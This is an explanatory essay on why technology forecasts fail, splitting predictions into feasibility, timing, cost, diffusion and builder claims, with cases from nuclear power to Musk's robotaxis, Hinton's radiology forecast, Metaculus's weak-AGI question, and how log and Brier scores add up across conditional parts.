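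Much of the gap between this 0.76 and Fye's 14% comes from the scoring rules. Suppose a forecaster said in 1995 that a certain weapon would exist in 2020, and an army had a working one in 2005. Kott and Perconti would give the forecast full credit. Fye's 30% rule allows seven and a half years either side of the date for a 25-year forecast, or 2012 to 2027, so the forecast would fail because the weapon came too soon. Kott and Perconti scored a feasibility claim with a deadline, whereas Fye and colleagues scored an estimate of the date.

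Kott and Perconti deleted qualifiers such as "if sufficient progress is made", which turned hedged predictions into firm ones. They excluded statements too vague to judge. The list also contains contradictions. One author predicted an electromagnetic gun on a gunship, and another predicted that no ground or air vehicle would carry one, so the list as a whole could not have scored 100%.

As in Albright's study, predictions about information technology did better. Those about sensors, computing and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti didn't count technologies that appeared without anyone predicting them, which they consider a profound limitation. A forecaster can score high on feasibility by predicting only a few safe things.

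Few researchers have checked the accuracy of diffusion forecasts separately. TechCast, a forecasting project, is an exception. Its experts predict the year in which 30% of potential users in industrialised countries will have adopted a technology. Kott and Perconti report that its forecasts ten years ahead were typically off by one to three years. That is very accurate, but TechCast apparently relied on expert opinion to decide when a technology had reached 30%.

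Most old diffusion forecasts don't have a clear threshold. Muehlhauser gives the example of a 1964 forecast that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet could fulfill this forecast in different decades, depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Readers can score the feasibility claim in such a forecast, but the diffusion claim is too vague to score.

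### Five technologies, claim by claim

The retrospective studies report averages and rarely discuss cost or who built the technology. The records for individual technologies are more complete, but people remember these five because of how they turned out, so they are not a reliable sample for estimating how often each kind of claim fails.

**Nuclear power.** In the mid-1960s a New Jersey utility ordered the Oyster Creek reactor because it expected the plant to compete on price. Resources' *Nuclear Reactions*, written while the plant was under construction, describes this as the first such decision in the United States. It predicted that reactors would approach 5% of the country's generating capacity within a few years, which they did by about 1973. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. Actual capacity that year was just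 under 100 gigawatts.

Forecasters were right that nuclear power would work. By about 1985, 26 countries had a total of 342 nuclear plants, and reactors supplied roughly half of the electricity in France and Belgium, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Atomic Energy, 1945–1985*. But US companies were abandoning plants because of high costs and court fights. In 1986, the US Energy Department found that reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 had cost about three times the original estimates on average.

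The capacity forecast also depended on how much electricity people would want. According to an essay from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, models from the early 1970s drastically overestimated US energy demand in 2000 because they extended trends from a time when oil was cheap. So the diffusion claim could have been wrong even if reactors had cost what their builders promised.

Kahn and Wiener suspected that construction of fast-breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they use, would start in the mid-1970s and that the reactors would be widespread in the 1980s and 1990s. France and the Soviet Union had breeders running by 1973, slightly earlier than predicted, but only a few countries ever built one.

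Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde, a supersonic airliner, and planned to have it in service by about 1970. It first flew in 1969 and entered service in 1976. The engineers were right that an airliner could cross the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound. But development cost many times the first estimate, the plane burned a lot of fuel, and the United States banned supersonic flights over land because of the noise. Airlines had taken options on more than 100 Concordes, but only 14 flew for airlines, all for British Airways and Air France.

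The American government backed a bigger and faster plane from Boeing, but Congress stopped the funding in 1971. A Soviet airliner, the Tu-144, first flew two months before Concorde but carried passengers on only 55 flights. Anyone predicting who would build the first supersonic airliner would have needed to specify whether "first" meant the first flight or the first paying passengers.

AT&T, which then ran most of the American telephone system, started selling a video telephone service called the Picturephone in Pittsburgh in 1970. Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion* reports that the company predicted 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s. Digital Trends reports a lower forecast for 1975, 50,000 sets in 25 cities, but the same million for 1980. A year after the launch, there were 33 sets in Pittsburgh.

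The video telephone service worked, but each line needed three pairs of wires instead of one, and an amplifier every mile. Gizmodo's *A Brief History of the Videophone That Almost Was* reports that the service cost about $169 a month and had 100 subscribers nationwide in 1973. A video telephone is also of little use until other people have one, so the small number of subscribers discouraged others from joining.

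AT&T had spent an estimated $500 million on the Picturephone. According to NYU Poly Archives' *The PicturePhone*, its failure surprised the company because the technical achievements of its research arm, Bell Labs, had always become commercial successes until then. AT&T's managers had inferred diffusion from feasibility.

Young and Maderer (2020) point out in *Fifty Years Into "Picturephones," CMU Revamps Original Machine With Modern Twist* that video calls are now ordinary, through services such as FaceTime, Skype and Zoom. AT&T was therefore right that people would want to see each other while they talked, but it was wrong by decades about when, and wrong about who would supply the service.

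**Communications satellites.** In 1945 the British writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed relaying radio and television around the world through three stations in a 24-hour orbit, so that each would stay above the same point on Earth. He thought this might be half a century away. The first such satellite went up in 1964, and a commercial one followed in 1965.

Clarke imagined space stations with crews. The electronics of 1945 used glass valves, which burned out and needed replacing, but the transistor later made reliable unmanned satellites possible. This helps explain his 30-year error about the date, since launching a small unmanned satellite is far easier than keeping people in orbit. Nobody has ever built a crewed relay station, so that part of his prediction failed, but he was right that satellites in geostationary orbit would relay communications around the world.

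**Solar panels.** Bell Labs demonstrated a practical silicon solar cell in 1954, so later forecasts were mostly about cost. A 2021 paper by Meng and colleagues compared cost forecasts for energy technologies with the costs observed in 2019. Statistical models that extended past costs did better than experts, but both underestimated progress for almost every technology. Solar panels became much cheaper than the experts had expected.

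Forecasts of diffusion were also too low. For years the International Energy Agency published scenarios in which yearly solar panel installations levelled off, while actual installations kept growing. The builders changed too, as Chinese companies went from minor producers in 2000 to making more than 80% of the world's panels.

| Forecast | Feasibility | Timing | Cost | Diffusion | Builder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
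| Nuclear power, 1960s and 1972 | Right | Right for the first plants | Far too low | US capacity in 2000 was about an eighth of the lowest forecast | No clear forecast |
| Supersonic airliners, 1960s | Right | About six years late | Far too low | 14 in airline service, after options on more than 100 | Boeing never built its plane |
| Picturephone, 1970 | Right | Mass use came decades late | Too expensive for customers | About 100 subscribers in 1973, against at least 50,000 forecast for 1975 | Wrong: other companies succeeded |
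| Communications satellites, 1945 | Right about the relay, wrong about the crew | Came 30 years early | No clear forecast | Right | No clear forecast |
| Solar panels, 2000s | Already shown | Cheap panels came early | Too high | Too low | No clear forecast |

The forecasts did well on feasibility in all five cases. Their cost estimates were too low for large projects built a few at a time and too high for solar panels, which factories made by the million. The satellite and solar panel cases also show that forecasters who get the technology right are not always too optimistic about when it will arrive.

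### Right idea, wrong year, wrong company

The writer Gwern Branwen makes a general argument from cases like the Picturephone in *Timing Technology*. He begins with Stewart Brand's 1988 book about the MIT Media Lab, a research group that was designing future digital devices. Reading it decades later, Branwen found that the researchers' expectations about networks, screens and pocket computers had largely come true, but hardly any of the people in the book had become rich from these technologies. Other people had, often because they happened to start a few years earlier or later.

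The Media Lab got feasibility right but got the date and the builder wrong. Branwen thinks this is normal. A product becomes practical only after several bottlenecks have been removed, such as weak processors, poor screens or slow networks, and nobody can say exactly when that will be. A company that starts too early runs out of money, and one that waits for proof loses the market to someone else. A correct forecast of what will happen is therefore nearly useless to the person who makes it.

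Some early smartphone forecasts got the product right but the timing wrong. General Magic, founded in 1989, envisioned small networked touchscreen devices much like later smartphones, but it was Apple and Google that succeeded with them many years later. One investor recalled expecting smartphones to take off in mid-2004 and being disappointed repeatedly until adoption suddenly soared. Similarly, the online pet shop Pets.com collapsed after the dot-com boom, but by 2021 the stock market valued Chewy, which sells pet food online, at about $30 billion.

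Virtual reality fits the argument less well. People had foreseen it by the 1950s, long before computers were fast enough. But Palmer Luckey, the founder of the headset company Oculus, says that someone could have built his device in 2007 and that nobody was paying attention. If so, the last few years of delay came from a lack of interest rather than a technical bottleneck.

Branwen accepts that people remember successful companies and forget failed ones, but the same bias affects the predictions he praises. He didn't list every expectation in Brand's book and count how many came true. A reader in the 2010s easily recognises the ideas that became part of daily life and may overlook the ones that led nowhere.

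The Media Lab also worked on computers and communication, the field where Kahn and Wiener were right about 80% of the time. Kahn and Wiener's full list is a better test because it includes ideas that people have since forgotten. Human hibernation, for example, has not arrived at all, let alone arrived late and made money for a different company. The claim that a forecast was "right, only early" also can't be disproved while the technology might still come.

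Writers also pick out forecasts that seem to have failed. For decades the videophone was a standard example of a foolish prediction, until smartphones made video calls ordinary. Muehlhauser complains that most arguments about long-range forecasting consist of a few chosen hits or misses, depending on which side the writer is on.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, tried to avoid both kinds of selection. In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, he describes asking the research firm Arb Research to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because readers call them the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, not because their predictions were good. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of their non-fiction. On predictions at least 30 years ahead, Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time and Heinlein about 35% of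 the time.

A success rate like this scores the event and its date together, and it depends heavily on how bold the predictions were. Heinlein got some predictions right by saying there would be no time travel. Arb therefore also rated each prediction's difficulty, from common knowledge to "prescient". Karnofsky was most impressed by Asimov, whose correct predictions were detailed and not obvious. Karnofsky calls the three writers' overall record mediocre but not hopeless.

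Accuracy scores also depend on who grades the forecasts. Hinesight, a professional futurist's blog, reports that he and his colleagues were about 67% accurate when he reviewed their work, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed that 78% of his own predictions were exactly right and 3% were wrong. Albright's independent panel gave Kahn and Wiener much lower marks. These scores aren't directly comparable because the forecasts were different, but people who grade their own forecasts can also decide what a vague prediction meant and which misses to excuse.

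Muehlhauser's impression, from an earlier post, *Futurism's Track Record*, is similar to Branwen's. He thinks futurists have been much better than most educated people at seeing what would be feasible, but too optimistic about dates and poor at predicting which products would sell or how society would change. This fits Wise's result about effects and the Picturephone, but it fits less well with the 187 events in Mullins's study that never happened. His claim about feasibility is probably true for computing and much less certain for other fields.

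### How long adoption takes

Forecasters who expect a technology to work can use history to estimate how long it will take to spread. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. The adoption lag, which they define as the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a given country, averaged 45 years. The lag varied widely between technologies and between countries, and was shorter for newer technologies.

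The 45-year figure covers many poor countries, so it is a bad estimate of how long American companies will take to adopt something. It also measures when a technology arrives, not how many people use it. In later work with Martí Mestieri, Comin found that the gap in arrival times between rich and poor countries had shrunk, while the gap in how intensively people used the technologies had grown. A forecast that a technology will "reach" a country by some date could be right while most people there still don't have it.

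Adoption lags also have a selection problem, because Comin and Hobijn could measure them only for technologies that spread, such as railways, telephones and cars. Data like these leave out the Picturephone, which almost nobody adopted. A forecaster who wants to know when half of firms will use a new machine therefore needs to estimate both the chance that it will spread at all, which adoption lags can't supply, and how long it will take if it does.

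## How does a compound claim hide the part that failed?

When a forecaster combines how likely a machine is to spread and how long that will take in one claim, the two estimates are judged together. If the claim proves false, that result alone doesn't show which estimate was wrong.

A prediction that combines all five claims comes true only if every one of them does. Five claims that can each be right or wrong make 2⁵ = 32 combinations, though some are impossible, since nobody can adopt a machine that doesn't exist. When the prediction fails, most of the combinations with at least one wrong claim are still possible, so the failure alone doesn't show which claims were wrong.

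Learning that a compound claim was false can even increase disagreement. Suppose an engineer and a sceptic both give a 28.5% chance that AI will read most hospital scans by 2035. The engineer thinks there is a 95% chance that AI will be good enough and, if it is, a 30% chance that hospitals will use it for most scans (0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285). The sceptic puts these chances at 30% and 95%. In 2035, AI does not read most scans. By Bayes' rule, the engineer should raise the chance that AI wasn't good enough from 5% to about 7% (0.05 ÷ 0.715), and the sceptic should raise it from 70% to about 98% (0.70 ÷ 0.715). Both made the same forecast, saw the same result and reasoned correctly, yet they now disagree more about whether AI was good enough. They would also receive the same score, which is a problem covered in the next section.

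In real cases people have more evidence than a single yes or no, but a vague prediction lets them choose which evidence counts. Someone who predicted that AI would replace radiologists can cite a test in which a program read scans well. A critic can cite hospital payrolls, and both are interpreting the prediction fairly.

Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* publishes predictions every autumn and grades them a year later. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean analysis, the report grades a prediction with several conditions on all of them, not on the easiest one. Of its ten predictions from the previous year, two came true, five came partly true and three failed. The rule stops the forecaster from claiming too much, but readers still have to find out which part of a "partly true" prediction failed.

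The rule also works only if a prediction states its conditions. The last of the 2026 report's nine new predictions is "AGI 2027". The report doesn't define the term, so whoever grades the prediction next autumn will have to decide what it meant. Lee contrasts this with a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which defined AGI as AI that beats top experts at 90% of non-physical tasks for at most five times the human price. The panel's median date for AGI was 2050.

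### "Only the timing was off"

Philip Tetlock, an American psychologist, gathered forecasts from political experts for almost 20 years and published the results in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, each expert spread ten points over three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground at the next election, holding its position or strengthening it. Because the experts had given numbers, Tetlock could see how they reacted when they were wrong.

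Most of them had a reason why the failure didn't count. SoBrief's *Expert Political Judgment*, a summary of the book, and CXO Advisory, in notes on its fourth chapter, list several of these defences. Applied to AI, they might sound like this:

| Defence | How it might sound | What the forecaster could have written down beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| An outside shock changed the conditions | "Regulators blocked it" | A conditional question that is void if regulators refuse |
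| It almost happened | "One more year of funding and it would have worked" | The exact result that counts as success |
| Only the timing was off | "It's coming, just later" | A date |
| The subject is too unpredictable | "Nobody could have known" | Probabilities that reflect this doubt |
| It was the right mistake to make | "Better to warn people too early than too late" | The forecast, kept separate from the advice |
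| Bad luck | "I said 80%, so one failure in five is normal" | Probabilities for many questions, so that luck averages out |

Each of these excuses is sometimes true. A forecaster who gives 80% should be wrong one time in five, and regulators do block things. Tetlock's evidence of bias is that the experts blamed bad luck for their failures far more often than they credited good luck for their successes. An earlier paper, *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses* (Tetlock, 1998), found that experts tended to reject stories about how history could easily have gone another way when those stories threatened their theories of the past. This tendency was strongest in experts who liked simple explanations and firm answers.

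In his talk *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (2007), Tetlock traces his interest in forecasting to the 1980s. American liberals had been sure that Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot, and conservatives had been sure that the Soviet Union was permanent. When Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and the Soviet Union later collapsed, advisers on both sides explained away their predictions. Tetlock calls this an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", a situation in which no one's beliefs can be corrected, whatever happens.

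A technology forecaster's most useful defence is "only the timing was off", because it replaces a failed claim about timing with a claim that the technology is feasible at some unspecified date, which waiting can't disprove.

A forecaster who registers a timing claim in advance can't hide a missed deadline, because the claim fails for good when its date passes. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026), which lists 29 such failures, doesn't count a later arrival as meeting the original deadline. The forecaster can still earn credit for a separate feasibility claim if the predicted development eventually arrives. Others can then check the excuse that "only the timing was off", because it requires every other claim to have come true.

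A forecast that gives several dates is better than one that gives a single date. Suppose a forecaster gives a technology a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, 50% by 2032 and 90% by 2045. If it hasn't arrived by 2033, the forecast has missed modestly. If it hasn't arrived by 2046, the forecaster can't say it is merely late without admitting that an outcome they thought only 10% likely has happened.

Sometimes only the timing is wrong, and then it helps to know how long the delay was. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that what AI company leaders said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months. A reader can triple the leaders' predicted times to get a cautious estimate, but couldn't do so if told only "It's coming, just later".

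### Three AI forecasts, claim by claim

Elon Musk, Geoffrey Hinton and Dario Amodei each made a forecast that people still quote as a success or a failure. All three deadlines have passed, and as of December 2026 the parts look like this:

| Claim | Musk, 2019: a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Hinton, 2016: AI better than radiologists within five years | Amodei, 2025: AI writing 90% of code in three to six months |
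|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Held, if remote human help is allowed | Partly held: AI helps radiologists find more cancers | Held |
| Timing | Failed | Failed for the whole job; too vague to judge for single tasks | Failed for the industry |
| Cost | $30,000 a year in profit per car; failed | Never stated | Never stated |
| Diffusion | Failed | Implied by his advice; failed | Failed at the deadline; Anthropic reached 90% later |
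| Builder | Failed | Never stated | Never stated |

### A million robotaxis

At an investor event in April 2019, Musk said that "next year for sure, we will have over a million robo taxis", according to Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day*. He began the same sentence with a looser date, "a year, maybe a year in three months". The Truth About Cars' *Horses and Guinea Pigs* (2019) quotes another version, in which Tesla would have over a million cars with full self-driving a year from then. This is a weaker claim, since a self-driving car sitting in its owner's garage would satisfy it but not the claim about taxis on the road.

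Musk had already separated some of the parts himself. He expected Tesla's cars to drive themselves to the company's own satisfaction by the second quarter of 2020, with regulatory approval to follow. He admitted that Tesla wouldn't have approval everywhere, but Autocar's *Elon Musk claims Tesla will have robotaxis on roads by 2020* reports that he was confident of getting it somewhere, "literally next year". He couldn't fairly blame regulators afterwards, because he had made a forecast about them too.

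The claim about money was the weakest. Tesla estimated that each car would bring its owner a gross profit of $30,000 a year. When asked about some of the figures, Musk replied, "We just randomly threw some numbers on there."

Neither the taxis nor the profits existed by the end of 2020. In mid-2026, according to Brooks, Tesla's gold-painted taxis still had a human driver, either in the car or following in another one. Waymo did build a large service, with driverless taxis in five major American cities in 2025 and plans to reach ten in 2026. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo gave more than half a million rides a week. Spread across a million robotaxis, that would be about one ride per car every two weeks. Fortune also reported that Waymo had paused freeway trips for the second time that year, after California barred its cars from freeways.

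Musk excused lateness in advance, telling the same audience that the only fair criticism of his promises was that "sometimes they're not on time". For the robotaxis, that defence doesn't cover two other failures, the number of cars and who built them. Six years after the deadline, nobody runs close to a million, and a competitor runs the leading service. Musk was right that a car can carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, but this was the part of his claim that added least, because other companies were working on it too.

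### Does Waymo count?

Brooks disputes even the part of the prediction that came true. He argues that when companies promised self-driving taxis, they meant cars that would drive themselves, and Waymo's cars rely on the remote staff, customer agents and gig workers described earlier. He uses the phrase "hemming and hawing" for how he treats cases like this, where something looks like an achievement he had said would take much longer but isn't what its makers promised.

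Critics could object that Brooks's definition moves the goalposts. A passenger gets into an empty car and arrives at the right address, and most passengers would neither notice nor care if an employee somewhere had told the car to ignore a broken traffic light. The objection is stronger because Brooks is judging his own forecasts. He predicted that no driverless taxi service would offer arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points in a major American city before 2032, even within a restricted area. Waymo's service already looks very close to that, so the forecast has probably failed under the looser definition, though it is still open under his.

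Brooks could answer that the industry changed the definition first. He makes the same complaint about "flying cars", a term that used to mean vehicles that could drive on roads and fly, and now means electric helicopters without wheels. He has also relaxed his own rule once. For his forecast that 50 big American cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028, he now counts services with remote human help, but not ones with a safety driver in the front. The change doesn't affect his forecast, because Waymo won't reach 50 cities in time under either rule.

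"At the time I meant really driverless", he writes of the original forecast. He may well have, but he didn't write that down, so it can't settle an argument eight years later. Two written feasibility claims would have settled it, one for a taxi with nobody inside, which Waymo has achieved, and one for a taxi that needs no human help, which it has not.

### Stop training radiologists

In 2016 Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". (Deep learning is the training of large neural networks on examples.)

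AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that marks public predictions, lists this one as "Radiologists obsolete" and grades it "Missed". Its test is whether AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, through falling demand or numbers. The prediction clearly fails that test. The number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and a 2025 projection shows the supply growing by a further 25.7% by 2055, with the shortage continuing.

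But Hinton's second sentence is about whether deep learning would do better than radiologists, and doesn't mention jobs. The website therefore graded a claim about diffusion when he had made one about feasibility and timing. His first sentence did imply a claim about jobs, because an American doctor needs about five years of training after medical school to become a radiologist, and telling people not to start makes sense only if hospitals won't want them in the following decades. Even if a machine read every scan better than a person, hospitals might still need radiologists, for example to take responsibility for the diagnosis or to handle a growing number of scans. Hinton inferred diffusion from feasibility, as AT&T's managers had done with the Picturephone.

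The feasibility claim is harder to grade because "do better" could mean at one kind of scan or at a radiologist's entire job. The strongest recent evidence comes from a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could have been chance. In the interim results, AI had cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

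Hinton's defenders and critics can both cite this trial. AI clearly improved cancer detection and removed a large share of the reading work, which supports his view of where the technology was going. But the trial compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, and did not test AI alone. It also came out five years after his deadline. The reduced workload could in time lower the demand for radiologists, but so far the time saved has gone towards covering the shortage of them.

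If Hinton had registered two separate claims in 2016, one that a program would read mammograms better than the average radiologist by 2021 and one that the United States would have fewer radiologists by 2025, the second could be settled by counting radiologists. Testing the first would have required a trial in which AI read mammograms without a radiologist.

### Ninety per cent of the code

In March 2025 Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest. AI Forecast Ledger marks this "Missed". Keenable agrees, citing later public estimates of around 25–30% at major companies.

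In a securities filing that Infobae covered in October 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions that September. Amodei's forecast didn't specify which programmers it covered, so its defenders can cite this figure. But 90% of the code at one AI company is a much smaller claim than 90% of the world's, and Keenable notes that the percentage varies between organisations. That September was also a year after the forecast's last possible deadline.

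AI's share of code has risen since the 25–30% estimates. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of the changes. An AI that writes most of the lines may therefore still need a programmer for nearly every change, which Amodei's percentage doesn't measure.

The percentage also hides the total. AI's share of code can pass 90% simply because AI adds a great deal of new code, without replacing anything that people used to write. Anthropic reported that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If engineers had typed 10% of that themselves, they would have been writing over 4.5 times as much by hand as their whole output in 2024. That is implausible, and the company describes them as increasingly directing and reviewing the work,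 but it shows that a 10% share can be more code than people wrote before.

A study reported by Ars Technica in October 2026, and cited in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), found that coding agents increased the amount of code but not the amount of finished software. The time saved went into human review. So a critic who reads Amodei's forecast that "AI will write 90% of code" as a claim about software companies' productivity can call it wrong even at companies where the percentage is right. The forecast didn't cover productivity or jobs, and it gave no price.

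### One system, four tests

The cases so far went wrong because the forecaster left the terms vague. A question with careful resolution criteria can have the opposite fault, where one odd requirement decides the outcome regardless of whether the others are met.

The best-known example is on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked for the date at which a single unified system would be able to do four things:

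- pass a text-only Turing test, in which judges chat with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which, at the level of the silver medal in a contest called the Loebner Prize
- resolve Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big"
- score as well as the top quarter of students on the maths section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data
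- learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

The question resolves when the last of its tests is passed, so its probability by any given year can't be higher than that of the least likely test. If three of the tests each have a 95% chance of being passed by then and the fourth has a 40% chance, the joint probability is at most 40%, and about 34% if the four are independent.

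Forecasters have disagreed about which test that is. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that the Turing test was the hardest, because only there does an opponent try to make the machine fail. By February 2026, Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) was reporting the view of Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that only the Atari game remained. He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. On a related betting market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a trader who bet on "no" cited *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for one unified system.

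Mollick's list shows why that second reason matters. A different model passed each of the three tests, so strictly no single model had passed two. A current model could very probably pass all three, but someone has to run the tests, and few people have a reason to run old tests on a new model. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with the tests researchers have proposed for general intelligence, but the only evidence it found for Turing's test came from earlier GPT models. The question's full title requires that the system be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", so part of the forecast is about what researchers will bother to do.

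Each test also has its own problem. An ordinary chatbot may fail a Turing test because its makers trained it to admit that it is an AI, or to refuse requests that a person would answer. Few companies publish which exam papers were in their training data, so outsiders can't easily check the SAT condition. The Loebner Prize, the contest behind the Turing test condition, no longer runs. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), resolved as "Ambiguous".

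The Atari game is probably the oddest of the four. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes several days of tests on Operator, an early OpenAI agent that controlled a web browser. It concludes that Operator met the original intent of the *Montezuma's Revenge* condition, although the agent struggled with the exact challenge. GPT-6 Astra has since scored nearly perfectly on the games of ARC-AGI-3, so it would be surprising if an AI couldn't learn a game from 1984 in 100 hours. As AI has improved, the gap between what the question was meant to detect and what it requires has widened.

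The Metaculus median moved from 2026 in February 2025 to 17 October 2027 in October 2025, and to 23 June 2028 in June 2026. AI advanced faster than most forecasters expected during this period, but a reader who used these dates to measure progress would conclude that it had slowed badly. The question is still open on Metaculus's latest listing, where about 1,800 people have forecast it. The median is 3 September 2027, and the middle half of the forecasts falls between September 2026 and November 2029.

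Separate questions on each part would show which one is delaying the whole, and Metaculus has a few. *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* drew 791 forecasters, who put the chance at 60% in 2024. A question about *Montezuma's Revenge* drew only 62, compared with about 1,700 for the four-part question at the time. It also allows the AI 30 minutes of play, while the four-part question allows 100 hours. Because of these differences, its forecast date doesn't show how much of the delay is due to the game.

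Replacing the four-part question with four single ones would drop the requirement that the same system do everything, though. The question includes that requirement because a program that only does maths and another that only plays games aren't general, however good they are. The requirement is a separate claim, and forecasters can't recover it from four dates. They would also have to forecast the joint probability, or ask about each test on condition that the same system has passed the other three.

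## How can each part be scored, and do the scores add up?

If an organiser asks about each part of a prediction assuming the earlier parts came true, they can score each answer separately. Suppose two people forecast whether, by the end of 2032, AI will do a certain job for less than a person's wage at most of the firms that need it done. The organiser asks each of them for three probabilities.

| Question | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
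|---|---|---|
| Will AI be able to do the job? | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| If so, will it cost less than a person? | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| If both, will most firms use it? | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| All three (the product) | 0.36 | 0.36 |

A believes the technology will work but isn't sure that firms will adopt it. B isn't sure about the technology but expects firms to adopt it quickly if it works and is cheap. They agree exactly on the compound claim.

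Suppose that by the end of 2032 AI can do the job cheaply but few firms use it, so the compound claim is false. Both forecasters gave it 36%, so both get a Brier score of 0.36² ≈ 0.13 and a log score of −ln 0.64 ≈ 0.45. The log scores for the separate questions are very different.

| Question | Answer | A's log score | B's log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able to do the job? | Yes | −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11 | −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69 |
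| Cheaper than a person? | Yes | −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22 | −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11 |
| Most firms use it? | No | −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69 | −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61 |
| Total | | 1.02 | 2.41 |

Lower scores are better, so A did much better overall, although B did slightly better on cost. Most of B's penalty comes from assigning an 80% probability to wide use.

### Why log scores add up

Together, each forecaster's three answers imply a probability for each of the four possible outcomes. Scoring those probabilities directly with the log score gives the same totals, 1.02 for A and 2.41 for B.

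| How it ends | A's probability | B's probability | A's log score | B's log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can't do the job | 0.10 | 0.50 | 2.30 | 0.69 |
| It can, but it's expensive | 0.18 | 0.05 | 1.71 | 3.00 |
| It can, cheaply, but few firms use it | 0.36 | 0.09 | 1.02 | 2.41 |
| It can, cheaply, and most firms use it | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1.02 | 1.02 |

The reason is the chain rule of probability. Write F for "AI can do the job", C for "it is cheap" and N for "few firms use it". Then

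P(F and C and N) = P(F) × P(C, given F) × P(N, given F and C).

For A this is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so

−ln P(F and C and N) = −ln P(F) − ln P(C, given F) − ln P(N, given F and C).

The left side is the log score for the full outcome, and the right side is the sum of the three scores. A's total beat B's by 1.39, or ln 4, because A gave the actual outcome four times the probability that B did.

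If all three parts come true, A and B tie at a total of 1.02, even though their scores on the separate questions differ. The tie is fair because they gave that outcome the same probability. Scoring the parts separately gives them different totals only when some part fails.

The rule needs conditional probabilities. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, points out that a forecaster gets the same log score for forecasting two events separately or together, but his version assumes that the events are independent, and feasibility and use aren't. If the organiser had asked for the unconditional probability of each stage (0.9, then 0.72 for "able and cheap", then 0.36 for all three) and added the log scores, A's total would have been 0.88 instead of 1.02. Feasibility would have counted three times, since each later claim includes it.

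Polson and Zantedeschi (2025), in *Entropy-Regularized Inference*, call this property aggregation coherence. For example, predicting the continent and then the country within it should earn the same total score as predicting the country directly. They prove that the log score and its rescaled versions are the only rules that have this property, are strictly proper (only honest answers get the best expected score) and depend only on the probability given to what happened.

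### Why Brier scores don't

On the separate questions, A's Brier scores are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.25, a total of 0.30. B's are 0.25, 0.01 and 0.64, a total of 0.90. The score for the four-way forecast is the sum of the squared gaps across all four endings, just as Brier's original version summed them for rain and no rain. This gives A 0.58 and B 1.21. Counting both sides of each yes-or-no question in the same way doubles the separate totals to 0.60 and 1.80, which still don't match the four-way scores.

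Polson and Zantedeschi give a smaller case, with three outcomes at 50%, 30% and 20%, of which the middle one happens. The direct Brier score is 0.25 + 0.49 + 0.04 = 0.78. If the forecaster first predicts whether the 50% outcome will happen, and then which of the other two will happen if it doesn't, the Brier scores are 0.50 and 0.32, which add up to 0.82. The total log score is the same either way, because 0.3 = 0.5 × 0.6.

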